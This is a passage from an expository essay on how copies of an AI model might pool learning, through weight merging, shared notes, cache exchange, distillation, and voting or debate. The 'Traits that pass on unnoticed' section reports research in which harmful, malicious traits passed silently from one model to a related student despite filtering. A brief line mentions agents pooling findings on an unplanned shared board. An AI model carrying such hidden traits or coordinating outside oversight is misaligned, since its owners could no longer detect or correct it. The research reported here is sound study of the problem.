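Averaging less often reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction shrank as networks grew. The copies also exchanged less than a hundredth as much data. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula in which error grows in proportion to the number of copies raised to the power 0.0116. Extended to 10,000 copies, it gives an error about 11 per cent higher than with one copy. By the same formula, using a network about a third as large, trained on a third as much text, would increase error by the same amount. But the tests used at most eight copies, so the real increase with 10,000 could be very different.

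The copies also spent little time apart. The longest interval in the tests was 300 steps, and error rose with the interval, though less so in larger networks. Charles and colleagues estimate that a step takes 26 seconds for a network with 405 billion weights, so 300 steps would last a little over two hours. The copies were reading random parts of the same body of text, so they were learning much the same things. Two copies that worked apart for a year, one as a programmer and the other as a surgeon, would have many more differences to reconcile.

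### Merging copies that have finished learning

Many methods for merging networks after separate training start from one formula, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ACLArena*, also use:

*θ*(merged) = *θ*₀ + *λ*₁(*θ*₁ − *θ*₀) + *λ*₂(*θ*₂ − *θ*₀) + …

Here *θ*₀ stands for the weights of the common checkpoint, and *θ*₁, *θ*₂ and so on stand for the weights of the separately trained copies. Each bracket is the change in one copy's weights from its training, and each *λ* sets how much of that change goes into the merged network.

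Suppose the checkpoint has two weights, both at zero. Copy A learns accounting, which changes its weights by (2, 0), and copy B learns French, which changes its weights by (0, 2). Averaging sets each *λ* to ½ and gives (1, 1), which keeps only half of each change. Adding sets each *λ* to 1 and gives (2, 2), so the merged network has both skills.

Adding overshoots when the copies have learned the same thing. If both moved their weights by (2, 0), adding would give (4, 0), twice what the skill requires, while averaging would give the correct (2, 0). If A moved the first weight by 2 and B moved it by −2, their changes would cancel under either method. Real copies would probably learn some lessons that are the same, some that differ and some that conflict, so no single *λ* would suit every lesson.

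Merging can also fail where joint training would succeed. The two-weight network in the discussion of forgetting had to output 2 when both inputs were 1, and 3 when only the first input was 1. If both weights start at zero, a copy trained on the first problem ends at (1, 1) and a copy trained on the second ends at (3, 0). Averaging these weights gives (2, ½), which outputs 2.5 and 2 instead of 2 and 3. Adding them gives (4, 1), which outputs 5 and 4. Joint training reaches (3, −1), which solves both problems. No merge that adds the two copies' changes in positive proportions can reach these weights, because the second weight must fall below zero and neither copy lowered it.

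In Hinton's example, 10,000 copies each finish a different course. Averaging their weights once at the end would keep only a ten-thousandth of each copy's change. If the courses had nothing in common, the merged network would be almost back at the checkpoint the copies started from. Adding the changes together would keep each one in full, but if they were unrelated and equally large, the weights would end up a hundred times as far from the checkpoint as any one course had taken them. The network might no longer work at that distance.

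Averaging throughout the courses avoids this problem, because each course keeps producing gradients until the network has learned it. In the example of accounting and French, suppose A's gradient on the first weight equals the weight's remaining distance to 2. With a step size of 1, averaging over two copies halves that distance each round, so the weight moves to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and reaches 1.998 after ten rounds. The second weight follows the same path. With 10,000 unrelated courses, each round would cover a ten-thousandth of the remaining distance, so learning 99 per cent of the material would take about 46,000 rounds. Larger steps would reduce that number as long as they did not disturb the other courses.

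Better merging methods take into account that some weights matter more to a skill than others. Phan, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging*, show that plain averaging is the best choice if every weight matters equally to every task. Otherwise, each copy should have more influence over the weights its skill depends on. Suppose the two weights are 2 and 0 in the accounting copy, and 0 and 2 in the French copy. If the first matters nine times as much to accounting as to French, and the second nine times as much to French as to accounting, the merged first weight is (9 × 2 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 1.8. The second is also 1.8, whereas plain averaging would make both 1. Phan and colleagues estimate importance from figures that a common training procedure already keeps, so they need neither the old data nor much extra computing.

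All these methods require each weight to do the same job in every copy. Two networks trained from different random starting points may put the same skill in different units, so averaging them could combine weights that do unrelated jobs. Copies of the same checkpoint start with every weight doing the same job, but nobody knows how many years they could learn separately before this stopped being true.

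### What merged agents keep

Yan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Information Seeking Agent Consolidation*, tested merging on agents with different jobs. They trained one model with 30 billion weights into three experts: one to search the web, one to read long documents and one to answer questions from a fixed collection of articles. They then merged the experts in 26 ways and compared the results with a single model trained on all the data.

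| Test | Specialist | Plain average | RegMean++ | Pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (GAIA) | 62.1 | 60.2 | 61.2 | 64.1 |
| Long documents (MMLongBench-Doc) | 64.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 63.6 |
| Questions from articles (HotpotQA) | 48.0 | 18.6 | 44.3 | 38.0 |

Plain averaging preserved almost all of the performance on web research and document reading but lost more than half of the score on HotpotQA. The averaged model did worse on HotpotQA than any of the three models that went into it, including the web and document experts, which scored 34.1 and 28.3 without being trained for it. Yan and colleagues note that the web and document experts use their tools in similar ways, while the third expert works quite differently.

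The best merging method, RegMean++, uses a small sample of each expert's inputs, without the correct answers. For each block of weights, it looks for values that give outputs as close as possible to each expert's on that expert's own inputs. In the two-weight network, this means finding weights that produce 2 when both inputs are 1, as the first copy does, and 3 when only the first input is 1, as the second copy does. Only (3, −1) does both, and joint training finds the same weights.

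When the experts were fully retrained networks, pooled training beat RegMean++ by 71.1 to 67.5 on an overall score used to rank the methods. With small adapters instead, RegMean++ won by 70.2 to 67.3. RegMean++ also did less damage to skills outside the three jobs. In the adapter experiment, pooled training lowered the model's score by 7.9 points on a mathematics test and 12.8 on a programming test, while RegMean++ lowered it by 2.5 and 7.3.

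Pooled training did have one advantage, on two harder web tests, where its model scored 28 and 34 per cent, compared with 21 and 24 for the web specialist and 19.5 and 22 for RegMean++. Experience from the other jobs may therefore have made the model better at web research than a specialist, which would be some evidence that shared learning could produce depth. But the tests had only 200 and 100 questions, so the difference could be due to chance.

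Results depended heavily on the merging method. One method, WUDI, was among the best with fully retrained experts, scoring 66.2 overall, but scored only 8.5 with adapters. To merge valuable copies safely, an owner would have to test the result and keep the originals.

The ACLArena experiments used a model of 8 billion weights and produced larger losses. Wang and colleagues trained the model in four stages, on mathematics, answering questions with a search engine, customer service for an online shop, and following detailed instructions. They then averaged the versions saved after each stage, counting each version equally. The last column below shows how much of a specialist's improvement over the untrained model remained in the merged model.

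| Skill | Before training | Specialist | Merged | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 6.5 | 25.8 | 14.8 | 43% |
| Answering by search | 13.3 | 49.9 | 39.0 | 70% |
| Shop service | 3.5 | 33.2 | 11.8 | 28% |
| Following instructions | 46.0 | 86.2 | 74.6 | 71% |

These were successive versions of one model, so the result is only indirect evidence about copies that learn in parallel. Because each version contains the changes from earlier stages, the average includes all of the mathematics training, three quarters of the search training, half of the shop training and a quarter of the instruction training. Yet it kept 71 per cent of the improvement in following instructions and only 43 per cent of the improvement in mathematics. The proportion of a change that remains after merging is therefore a poor guide to how much of the skill remains.

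The figures may also be too favourable. Elsewhere in the paper, an equal average that appears to be the same one scores only 10.3 on search and 3.6 on shop service. Wang and colleagues also tried giving one version most of the weight, which usually improved that version's skill and made others worse. With 60 per cent of the weight on the search version, for instance, the search score rose to 44.5 but the shop service score fell to 0.9.

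Wang and colleagues isolated the change that reinforcement learning had made at each of four stages and found that the changes were nearly perpendicular to each other, like (2, 0) and (0, 2). In a simple network, the skills could then be added together without loss, but in a deep network, changes to different weights can still interfere because each layer works on the output of the one before it.

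Distillation kept more of the improvement in all four skills than merging did, and Wang and colleagues' own method kept even more in three of them. Their method trains shared weights on examples of every skill, then adds a separate adapter for each job and switches on only the one the current job needs. It kept about 75 per cent of the mathematics improvement and at least 97 per cent of the others. Separate adapters may be enough for an owner who mainly wants breadth. But Wang and colleagues have not tested the method on tasks that need several skills at once. If the benefit of pooling comes from ideas that connect different fields, using one adapter at a time might lose it.

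### Merging more than a few copies

Some results show how merging changes as the number of networks rises. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, built 10,866 merged models from networks with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They trained experts in nine subjects and merged them in groups of one to nine. The average error closely followed

error = floor + A / (*k* + *b*),

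where *k* is the number of experts, *b* is a small correction and A sets how much there is to gain. If *b* is zero, merging five experts achieves 80 per cent of the possible improvement over a single expert, and merging nine achieves 89 per cent. In the tests, the gains flattened after about five or six experts. Larger networks had a lower floor, so they should be easier to merge.

The error kept falling as more experts were merged, but the paper's theory shows that it can fall only as far as the error of a network that has just the average change. Each expert's change consists of this average plus its own deviation from it. Merging more experts cancels out more of the deviations and keeps what the experts have in common.

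These experts had a lot in common. Five of the nine studied branches of mathematics, three studied sciences and one studied programming, and all of them learned from solutions written by the same AI model. If ten thousand copies learned unrelated trades, their changes would average out to nearly zero, leaving the merged network close to the checkpoint. Averaging would preserve a practice that all the copies discovered independently, but it would lose a trick that only one had learned, which is the kind of lesson pooling is supposed to spread.

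Other methods could avoid this by giving the experts unequal weight or by keeping the changes at full size. However, *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) proves an upper limit on what merging can achieve, because a network has limited usable room for separate changes. Each additional expert helps less than the one before, and past a certain number the improvement is no longer significant.

An owner could instead merge more often. The 1,000 programmers might combine their changes every night and start the next day from the result, so that lessons lost in one merge could come up again later. This would fall between DiLoCo, where copies work apart for at most a few hours, and the merging of finished experts. If it worked, it would be much closer to Hinton's description than a single merge at the end. But DiLoCo combined eight copies and the expert merge combined nine, far fewer than 10,000 copies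 with different jobs.

### Bits sent and bits learned

In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that digital copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their changes. According to the lecture notes, he estimates that a sentence of human speech carries about 100 bits.

A trillion weights at 16 bits each are 16 trillion bits. One copy could send them all in 40 seconds at 400 gigabits a second, the speed of the fastest network in the training-time estimates by Charles and colleagues. A person who spoke one sentence every five seconds would need about 25,000 years to say as many bits.

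Forty seconds is still too slow for averaging after every step. Sending the changes and receiving the result would take 80 seconds, or a year and a half over 600,000 steps. Averaging every 30 steps would cut the total to about 19 days. In practice, large training systems spread each copy over many chips with their own connections, which makes the exchange much faster.

But the number of bits a copy sends doesn't measure how much it has learned. An agent that discovers that electronics prices are in cents can share this in a sentence of about 100 bits, whereas sharing it by sending all its weights would take 16 trillion bits. DiLoCo also shows that most of the traffic is unnecessary, since copies that exchanged less than a hundredth as much data learned about as well.

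The amount of experience also limits how much new learning a copy can share. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, so a copy that processed ten tokens a second for a year would take in or produce no more than 5.4 billion bits of text. Its weights contain 3,000 times as many bits, so if it sends its weights, most of those bits cannot be new lessons from that year's text. Sending the text itself would take far less time, about a hundredth of a second at 400 gigabits a second, but the receiving network would then have to train on it.

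Together, 10,000 copies could produce up to 54 trillion bits of text in a year, more than three times as many bits as the weights contain. The network might still have room for what they learned, because much of the text would be repetitive and it wouldn't need to remember every word. But after enough years, it would have to grow larger or discard some of what its copies had learned.

### Merging brain emulations

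Brain emulations would not be mortal in Hinton's sense, because any suitable computer could run them. Unlike emulations of two different people, two emulations started from the same scan would have a common starting point, so their owner could apply the merging formula to their simulated connections. Nobody knows whether the merged emulation would work. Averaging gradients works because of a mathematical property of how artificial networks learn, and learning in brains may not have it. Brains also grow new connections and lose old ones, so after years apart some connections in one emulation would have no counterpart in the other.

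The literature on joining minds mostly considers connecting brains, rather than merging the learning of separate copies into one network. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) describes a hypothetical process that creates artificial connections between two or more brains. These connections might only improve communication, but at the extreme they might turn several minds into one, which the paper compares to reversing a split-brain operation (surgery that cuts the main link between the halves of a brain). *When Two Become One* (2024), a later paper on the ethics of such connections, still relies on hypothetical examples, from loosely connected pairs to fully merged minds.

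Joining 10,000 emulations in this way would produce one mind 10,000 times as large, because all the original neurons would remain. It would cost at least as much to run as the separate emulations did. By contrast, the weight averaging Hinton describes is supposed to produce a network of the original size that contains everyone's lessons and that the owner can copy as often as it likes. Until somebody finds a way to do that with emulations, the emulations would have to learn from each other much as people do, as Bostrom expected of the first ones.

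## Can copies teach each other by text, shared memory or imitation?

Copies can pass on what they have learned without anyone combining their weights. One copy can write notes or programs for the others, or hand over part of its working memory. The owner can also train a single network on records of what all the copies did, or train it to imitate their answers.

### Notes, programs and skills that are hard to put into words

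Suppose one of the company's programmers has spent its ten subjective years on payment systems. It has learned that a certain bank's server rejects amounts written with a comma. It can write that down in one sentence, and any other copy can use it at once. It will find it much harder to write down how it can tell, from a few lines of an error log, which of a hundred possible faults to check first.

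The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such skill tacit, and observed that "we can know more than we can tell". In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. He found nobody who had built a working one from written instructions alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who already had a working laser.

Copies should lose less than people do when they put what they have learned into writing, because the author knows exactly what its readers knew when they all started. Unlike an employer of people, the owner could also replace the other 999 programmers with duplicates of the payment expert. That would pass on everything the expert knows, including its tacit skill, but discard what the other 999 had learned in their own fields. Copies need to teach each other only when the owner wants to combine lessons from several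 of them.

Programs can carry some skill that notes leave out. *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and make tools. Groups of three agents played for 30 game days without a set task, each in its own copy of the same world. At every dawn, each agent reviewed its day. It kept private whatever concerned only itself, such as the position of its camp, and wrote general lessons and short programs for the group. The others could use the programs immediately. Every second day, a model merged the written lessons, combining duplicates and looking for conditions that might explain contradictions.

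The agents made heavy use of each other's programs. By the last day, each agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the main model in the study, could call about 132 programs, of which it had written only about 44. Programs by other agents stopped with an error in 5.6 per cent of calls, compared with 6.9 per cent for an agent's own. Programs therefore seem to have worked as well for other agents as for the agent that wrote them, although a program can run without an error and still fail to achieve anything.

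The results for written lessons were less straightforward. The table shows how many of 30 agents reached each of three stages of the game. Players need obsidian, a rock that forms where water meets lava, to build a gateway to another region, the Nether.

| Sharing | Diamond tools | Obsidian | Nether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs, and lessons merged every second day | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| Programs, and lessons passed on word for word | 14 | 0 | 0 |
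| None | 21 | 2 | 1 |

Agents that received every lesson word for word made less progress than agents that shared nothing. Two of them had complete instructions for making obsidian, followed them for days and still failed. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the unmerged records described the same failure several times and left little room for the rule that would have prevented it.

The experiments were small, however. Groups that merged their lessons reached obsidian in four runs out of ten, compared with two out of ten for groups that shared nothing, and that difference could be luck. In a side test with a weaker model, groups of five and eight agents got no further than a group of three, but each size had only one run. The full system also processed about 4.2 times as much text as agents without memory, mostly because of the nightly reviews and the merging.

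### The cost of reading what everyone writes

Three agents can easily read each other's notes, but a thousand cannot. If each of the company's 1,000 programmers writes one page a day, each has 1,000 pages to read, and together they read a million pages a day. With ten times as many programmers, each would have ten times as much to read, so the total would grow a hundredfold.

If 1,000 copies of an AI programmer each wrote a 500-word page a day for all the others, each copy would have to read about 660,000 tokens a day, at about 660 tokens a page. That would fill two thirds of a million-token context. A copy working at 100 tokens a second writes 8.6 million tokens a day, and reading a token takes about as much computation as writing one, so the reading would add about 8 per cent to the computation used for writing. With 10,000 copies, it would add about three quarters. With a million, each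 copy would have to read 76 times as much as it wrote.

The owner could use summaries to reduce how much each copy has to read. One copy condenses ten pages into one, another condenses ten of those summaries into one, and so on until a single page remains for all the copies to read. Alternatively, the copies could put all their pages in a shared store, and each could search it for the five pages that best fit its current task.

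| Method | Pages read per day, 1,000 copies | Pages read per day, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads everything | 1 million | 100 million |
| Summaries of ten pages at a time | 2,110 | 21,110 |
| Each copy looks up five pages | 5,000 | 50,000 |

With either method, the total grows only in proportion to the number of copies, but lessons get lost. The final summary has room for half a word from each of the 1,000 programmers. If each summariser has a 50% chance of keeping a lesson that only one copy reported, the lesson has a one in eight chance of surviving three rounds.

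Searching the shared notes keeps every page available, but a copy has to know what to look for. A copy that writes tax software might benefit from an idea in the payment expert's notes but never think to search for payments. Pooled learning was supposed to produce depth by connecting distant fields, and a filter that selects notes by their similarity to the current task is likely to leave out the notes that would make those connections.

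### Why sharing everything can hurt

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents pooled their findings on a shared message board that nobody had planned. *Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) aims to make such sharing deliberate and examines which past experience an agent should see.

They took the 301 problems in the benchmark by Asawa and colleagues, added 97 tasks from a simulated bank's customer service, and shuffled the seven kinds of work together. An agent might play a hand of poker, then query a database, then advise a bank customer. One version of the agent started each problem with no memory of earlier ones, and another kept a single history of all the problems. In a third version, a language model acted as a router. Before each problem, it either chose an existing group of past problems or started a new group, and the agent saw only that group's history. In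 the last version, the router could also choose the form of memory, such as a statistical model for a series of sales figures.

The table gives average scores over five runs. The maximum is 1, and on most tasks a score of 0 equals the result of a published reference system without memory.

| Model | No history | One history | Sorted histories | Sorted, with a choice of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
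| Gemini 3.7 Flash | −0.055 | −0.030 | 0.211 | 0.213 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.130 | 0.168 | 0.387 | 0.464 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.060 | 0.092 | 0.209 | 0.243 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.178 | 0.169 | 0.340 | 0.401 |

On average, a single history achieved only 1.5 per cent of the possible improvement over no history. Sorted histories achieved 22 per cent, and sorting combined with a choice of memory achieved 28 per cent. Opus 5 did slightly worse when it could see everyone's experience than when it could see none. But a plain history was the best method in the original benchmark, where each kind of problem came in its own sequence.

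A record of 50 poker hands hinders an agent that needs to know how a database stores its prices. The agent has to process the whole record and may draw on the wrong part of it. Sorting experience into separate memories and choosing which one to use cost 65 to 72 per cent less than keeping a single history.

Part of the advantage may simply come from having more room. The single history could hold 100,000 tokens, but so could each sorted history, so the agents with sorted histories could keep several times as much in total. Philip and colleagues also tested a store of short lessons from which the agent looked up the most relevant. Sorting brought no consistent benefit there, presumably because the search already selected relevant experience, as the router does.

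All the agents in this study worked one after another. When a thousand copies read and write shared notes at the same time, some will act on outdated versions of notes that others have just corrected, and nobody tested how much harm that does.

### Handing over working memory

A copy can send another copy its cache of intermediate results instead of a written note. Copies with the same weights can use each other's caches directly, while different models generally need translation, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains. Copies that had trained separately for a year might need translation too, so this method best suits copies whose weights stay the same.

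Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, built teams of agents in which only the last agent writes text. At each step, an agent uses its latest internal state as its next input, instead of choosing a token as an ordinary model would. After these steps, it passes its whole cache to the next agent. Across nine tests, accuracy was up to 14.6 per cent higher than with the comparison methods. The teams wrote at least 70 per cent fewer tokens than teams that exchanged text, and finished about four times as fast.

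Zou and colleagues call this exchange "lossless" and prove that the receiver gives the same output as if it had been given the sender's output directly. But the cache holds only what the sender has processed and generated in its current context. If the payment expert's skill is in its weights, sending its cache will not transfer that skill to the receiver.

When the context is ordinary text, an identical copy that reads it will compute the same cache, so sending the cache saves time but adds no information. The cache can carry something extra only if the sender also took internal steps that it never put into words. In practice, this may help little, since *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study by Wenzel in which the internal channel matched text but never did better.

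Caches are also much larger than the text they encode. In *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack*, Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026) put the cache for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, at 144 kilobytes per token. One page from each of the 1,000 programmers, a few megabytes of text in total, would become nearly 100 gigabytes of cache, which is more than an H100's memory can hold.

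In one test, three agents each read at least 40,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles, and a fourth had to answer a question from what they sent. Even with only three senders, sending everything left the receiver, Qwen 3 8B, too little room to answer any of the 50 questions. Each sender then used the receiver's question to pick out the parts that mattered. With a quarter of the material, the receiver answered 55.3 per cent of questions correctly and took a median of 192 seconds. When the senders wrote reports instead, it answered 40.7 per cent correctly and took a median of 612 seconds.

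Accuracy depended heavily on which material the senders chose. When they kept only a sixteenth of it, accuracy was 46 per cent if they used the real question to select it and 23 per cent if they used an unrelated one. Much of what they sent represented words from the original articles, so the result may partly show that well-chosen excerpts are better than a small model's summaries.

Patel expected far more from this channel. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he predicted "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". But in a footnote to the same passage, he suggested that firms may want to keep communication in discrete tokens, because a narrow channel forces the sender to compress information into insight.

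The experiments support the footnote more than the claim. Li, An and Du (2026), in *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay*, modified Zou and colleagues' system to keep only 10 to 20 per cent of the cache from each agent's prompt. Across nine tests, accuracy stayed close to that of the full exchange, and on several it was higher. Sending more of the cache therefore did not always help, but the compressed message was still not text, so the result does not show that words are the best channel.

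A receiver may also fail to use a message that was transmitted perfectly. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) replaced the sender's message with one about a different problem. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the right message raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points and the wrong one raised it by 8.3, so only 6.7 points of the gain depended on information about the problem at hand. For the larger Qwen3-8B, that part was 1.9 points of a 10-point gain, too little to distinguish from chance on 40 problems. The models and samples are small, but the results show that much of a team's improvement after exchanging messages can be unrelated to their content.

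Identical copies would avoid one common source of misunderstanding, because they attach the same meaning to the same internal state. They would still have to decide what to send and how to use what they receive, which these teams had trouble doing.

### Training one network on everyone's records

A complete record of the payment expert's work contains some of the skill that the expert's notes leave out. It shows which fault the expert checked first in each of thousands of cases. A network trained on this record learns to make similar choices, even if the expert never explained them, much as an apprentice learns by watching.

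At 100 tokens a second, the 1,000 programmers produce about 3.2 trillion tokens a year, roughly a tenth of the 30 trillion in the earlier example of a training run. Training once on all the programmers' text would take about a tenth of the compute used in the original training. The compute needed grows in proportion to the number of copies. After the training, every copy can load the new weights without reading the text.

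But a network trained on the records will also learn the copies' mistakes unless the owner removes them. That is easy when a mistake makes a program fail its tests, but much harder when a bad design causes trouble only three years later. The network may also barely learn rare lessons. The rule about commas, for example, may appear in only a handful of records among trillions of tokens. The owner could have a model write hundreds of exercises about the rule, but somebody first has to notice that it matters.

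Distillation can get more out of each example. An ordinary record shows only which token a copy chose, but a distilled network also learns the probabilities its teacher gave the alternatives. In 2015, Hinton and two colleagues at Google trained a small network to imitate a larger one that recognised handwritten digits, and removed every 3 from the small network's examples. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", the small network recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what 3s look like from the small probabilities the larger network gave to "3" when shown certain 8s and 2s.

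An owner could use the same method to turn a copy's notes into lasting skill. The copy with the notes would be the teacher, and the same network without them would be the student. Copies with fixed weights could then collect lessons as text, and the owner could build those lessons into the next version. In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues tested a similar method, in which the teacher could see a worked example. They reported that the student learned new tasks better than with ordinary training on the same examples and forgot less of what it already knew. But Mirtaheri and colleagues had mixed results when they combined this kind of self-teaching with context.

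In experiments by Wang and colleagues, distillation combined several specialists better than averaging did. But the student learns mainly from the cases the teacher demonstrates. Suppose the payment expert knows how to handle a fault that occurs once in 100,000 jobs. If it demonstrates 10,000 randomly chosen jobs, the fault has a 90 per cent chance of never coming up. Somebody therefore has to take more care in choosing what a copy teaches when its experience is unusual.

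### Traits that pass on unnoticed

Copies of one checkpoint may also teach each other things that do not appear in the examples. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain number, then trained a second copy of the original model on the sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, that copy named the owl about 12 per cent of the time before the training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

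Harmful traits transferred in the same way. One teacher had become malicious after training on insecure computer code. A student trained only on this teacher's numbers began to recommend crime and violence, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect depended on the teacher and the student having started from the same or nearly the same weights. As a simplified example, suppose one weight affects how much a model likes owls and also, slightly, which numbers it picks. Instructing or training the teacher to like owls has the effect of raising that weight. A student with the same original weights can match the teacher's numbers by raising the same weight, which also makes it like owls more. In an unrelated model, the choice of numbers may depend on different weights, so learning to match the teacher's numbers wouldn't change how much it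 likes owls. Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. If both networks start from the same weights and the teacher has taken a small training step, a small enough step of imitation cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the examples are about.

Copies meet that condition by definition, at least until they have trained separately for a long time. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a small student network to imitate a teacher network that could recognise digits. The student saw only images of random noise and matched only the teacher's extra outputs, which were unrelated to digits, yet it recognised more than half of the real digits in a test. So a copy might absorb some of an expert's tacit skill from work that never displays it, though nobody has shown this for a skill as complex as programming.

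The same effect makes pooled training harder to control. If one of the 1,000 programmers develops a bad habit, the owner can delete every record that shows it, but training on the remaining records can still pass it on. Written notes appear less likely to spread a habit this way, because the liking for owls did not spread when Cloud and colleagues put the numbers into a model's context instead of training it on them.

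## How much better do many copies think than one?

A thousand copies can outperform one even if they never learn from each other. They can attempt a problem a thousand times, combine a thousand opinions or divide up a large job. The benefit ranges from enormous to almost nothing, depending mainly on whether anyone can check the answers, how alike the copies' mistakes are and how easily the work divides.

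### When someone can check the answer

Some problems have solutions that are easy to recognise, such as a program that has to pass a set of tests or a proof that a computer can verify. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A copy with a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem will almost certainly fail. But if 1,000 such copies try, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, and with 10,000 copies the chance rises to 99.995 per cent.

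This works only if *p* is above zero for the problem in question. Suppose a copy solves one problem in 1,000 on average. If it has the same chance on every problem, 1,000 copies will solve 63 per cent of them. But if it has a 10 per cent chance on one problem in a hundred and no chance on the rest, 1,000 copies will solve only 1 per cent. Copies of one model have the same knowledge and the same gaps, so real results should fall between these extremes.

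In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) ran up to 30 copies of each of 13 small open models, none with more than 20 billion weights. On a set of school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34.3 per cent of the time on average, and at least one of 30 copies was right on 54.4 per cent of problems. If every problem had been equally hard for the copies, 30 attempts would have solved almost all of them. On competition mathematics, the corresponding figures were 29.7 and 47.1 per cent. Most of the models had to give their answer before explaining it, which lowered their scores.

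The check also has to be very reliable when success is rare. Suppose a test passes every correct answer and one in every 10,000 wrong answers. If one attempt in 1,000 is correct, about 91 per cent of the answers that pass will be right. If only one in 100,000 is correct, about 9 per cent will be right. Running more copies would then produce more true solutions, but about ten times as many false ones.

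### When the copies have to vote

Nobody can test today whether a product will sell next year. An AI's owner can average forecasts from many copies, but this removes only the errors that differ from copy to copy.

Suppose that two copies' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, so that a fraction *ρ* of the variance (a measure of how widely the errors spread) comes from a mistake they all share. Averaging *n* copies leaves the shared part alone and divides the rest by *n*. The variance of the average, as a fraction of one copy's, is

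*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*.

With fully independent copies, it would be 1/*n*. The *n* correlated copies are therefore worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones, a formula that comes from Leslie Kish's work on survey samples. However large *n* gets, the result never exceeds 1/*ρ*.

| Correlation | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
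| 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports the measured value used in the last row, an average error correlation of 0.77 among forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula, a million AI forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 would be worth less than two independent ones, while a large crowd of people would be worth between three and ten.

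*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 2,485 pairs of models from various companies and finds that when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Agreement was higher for more accurate models. If that pattern continues, better models will be less useful for catching each other's mistakes. Agreement was also slightly higher for models from the same company, and copies of a single model would presumably be even more alike.

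*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on Colombian law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

When many copies of one model vote, the winner is almost always the answer the model gives most often. If the model gives the right answer 45 per cent of the time and two wrong ones 30 and 25 per cent of the time, a vote of 1,000 copies will almost always be right, but it will almost always be wrong if the model's most common answer is wrong. Voting therefore helps on some questions and hurts on others, and Fortuna and Bertalanič found that these effects nearly cancelled out. On their five sets of questions, going from two copies to 30 raised the accuracy of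 the vote by between 0.3 and 1.3 points. For most purposes, 30 copies of a model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.53 independent ones.

Voting worked better for the two models that reasoned before answering. Going from one copy to 30 raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points, probably because different lines of reasoning lead to different mistakes. Today's leading models also reason first, so voting may help them more than the small gains of the other 11 models suggest.

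Averaging numerical estimates helped very little. When the models made rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities, about 87 per cent of their squared error came from mistakes that all samples from the same model shared. Averaging even an infinite number of copies could have removed only the other 13 per cent. Excluding the questions with implausible reference answers lowered the shared part only to 82 per cent.

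### When the copies talk to each other

Discussion might do better than voting, since a copy with a good argument could convince the others. But copies with bad arguments can be convincing too. Suppose that in each round of discussion, a copy with a wrong answer corrects it with probability *a*, and a copy with the right answer abandons it with probability *b*. The share of correct copies then moves towards

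*a* / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose that in each round of discussion, 30 per cent of the copies with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and 10 per cent of the copies with the right answer switch to a wrong one. The share with the right answer then moves towards 75 per cent, so discussion helps a group that starts at 60 per cent and harms one that starts at 90 per cent.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) uses this model to explain why debate often disappoints. It also reanalyses results by Choi and colleagues, in which a single attempt was right 67.0 per cent of the time on average. Debate among five agents raised that to 71.5 per cent, but a simple vote on their answers from before the debate reached 74.7 per cent. In the paper's own experiment with a small Llama model, five copies were unanimous and wrong on 16.4 per cent of questions after debating, compared with 2.4 per cent when they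 answered independently.

Much of the benefit of debate seems to come from having a second chance to think. In the school mathematics test by Fortuna and Bertalanič, copies that could revise their answers improved by 26.5 points with one partner and by 26.6 points with 29. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) showed some agents only their own earlier answers and showed others irrelevant answers to different problems. On open-ended mathematics, the two groups improved about equally, and real debate added little or no benefit.

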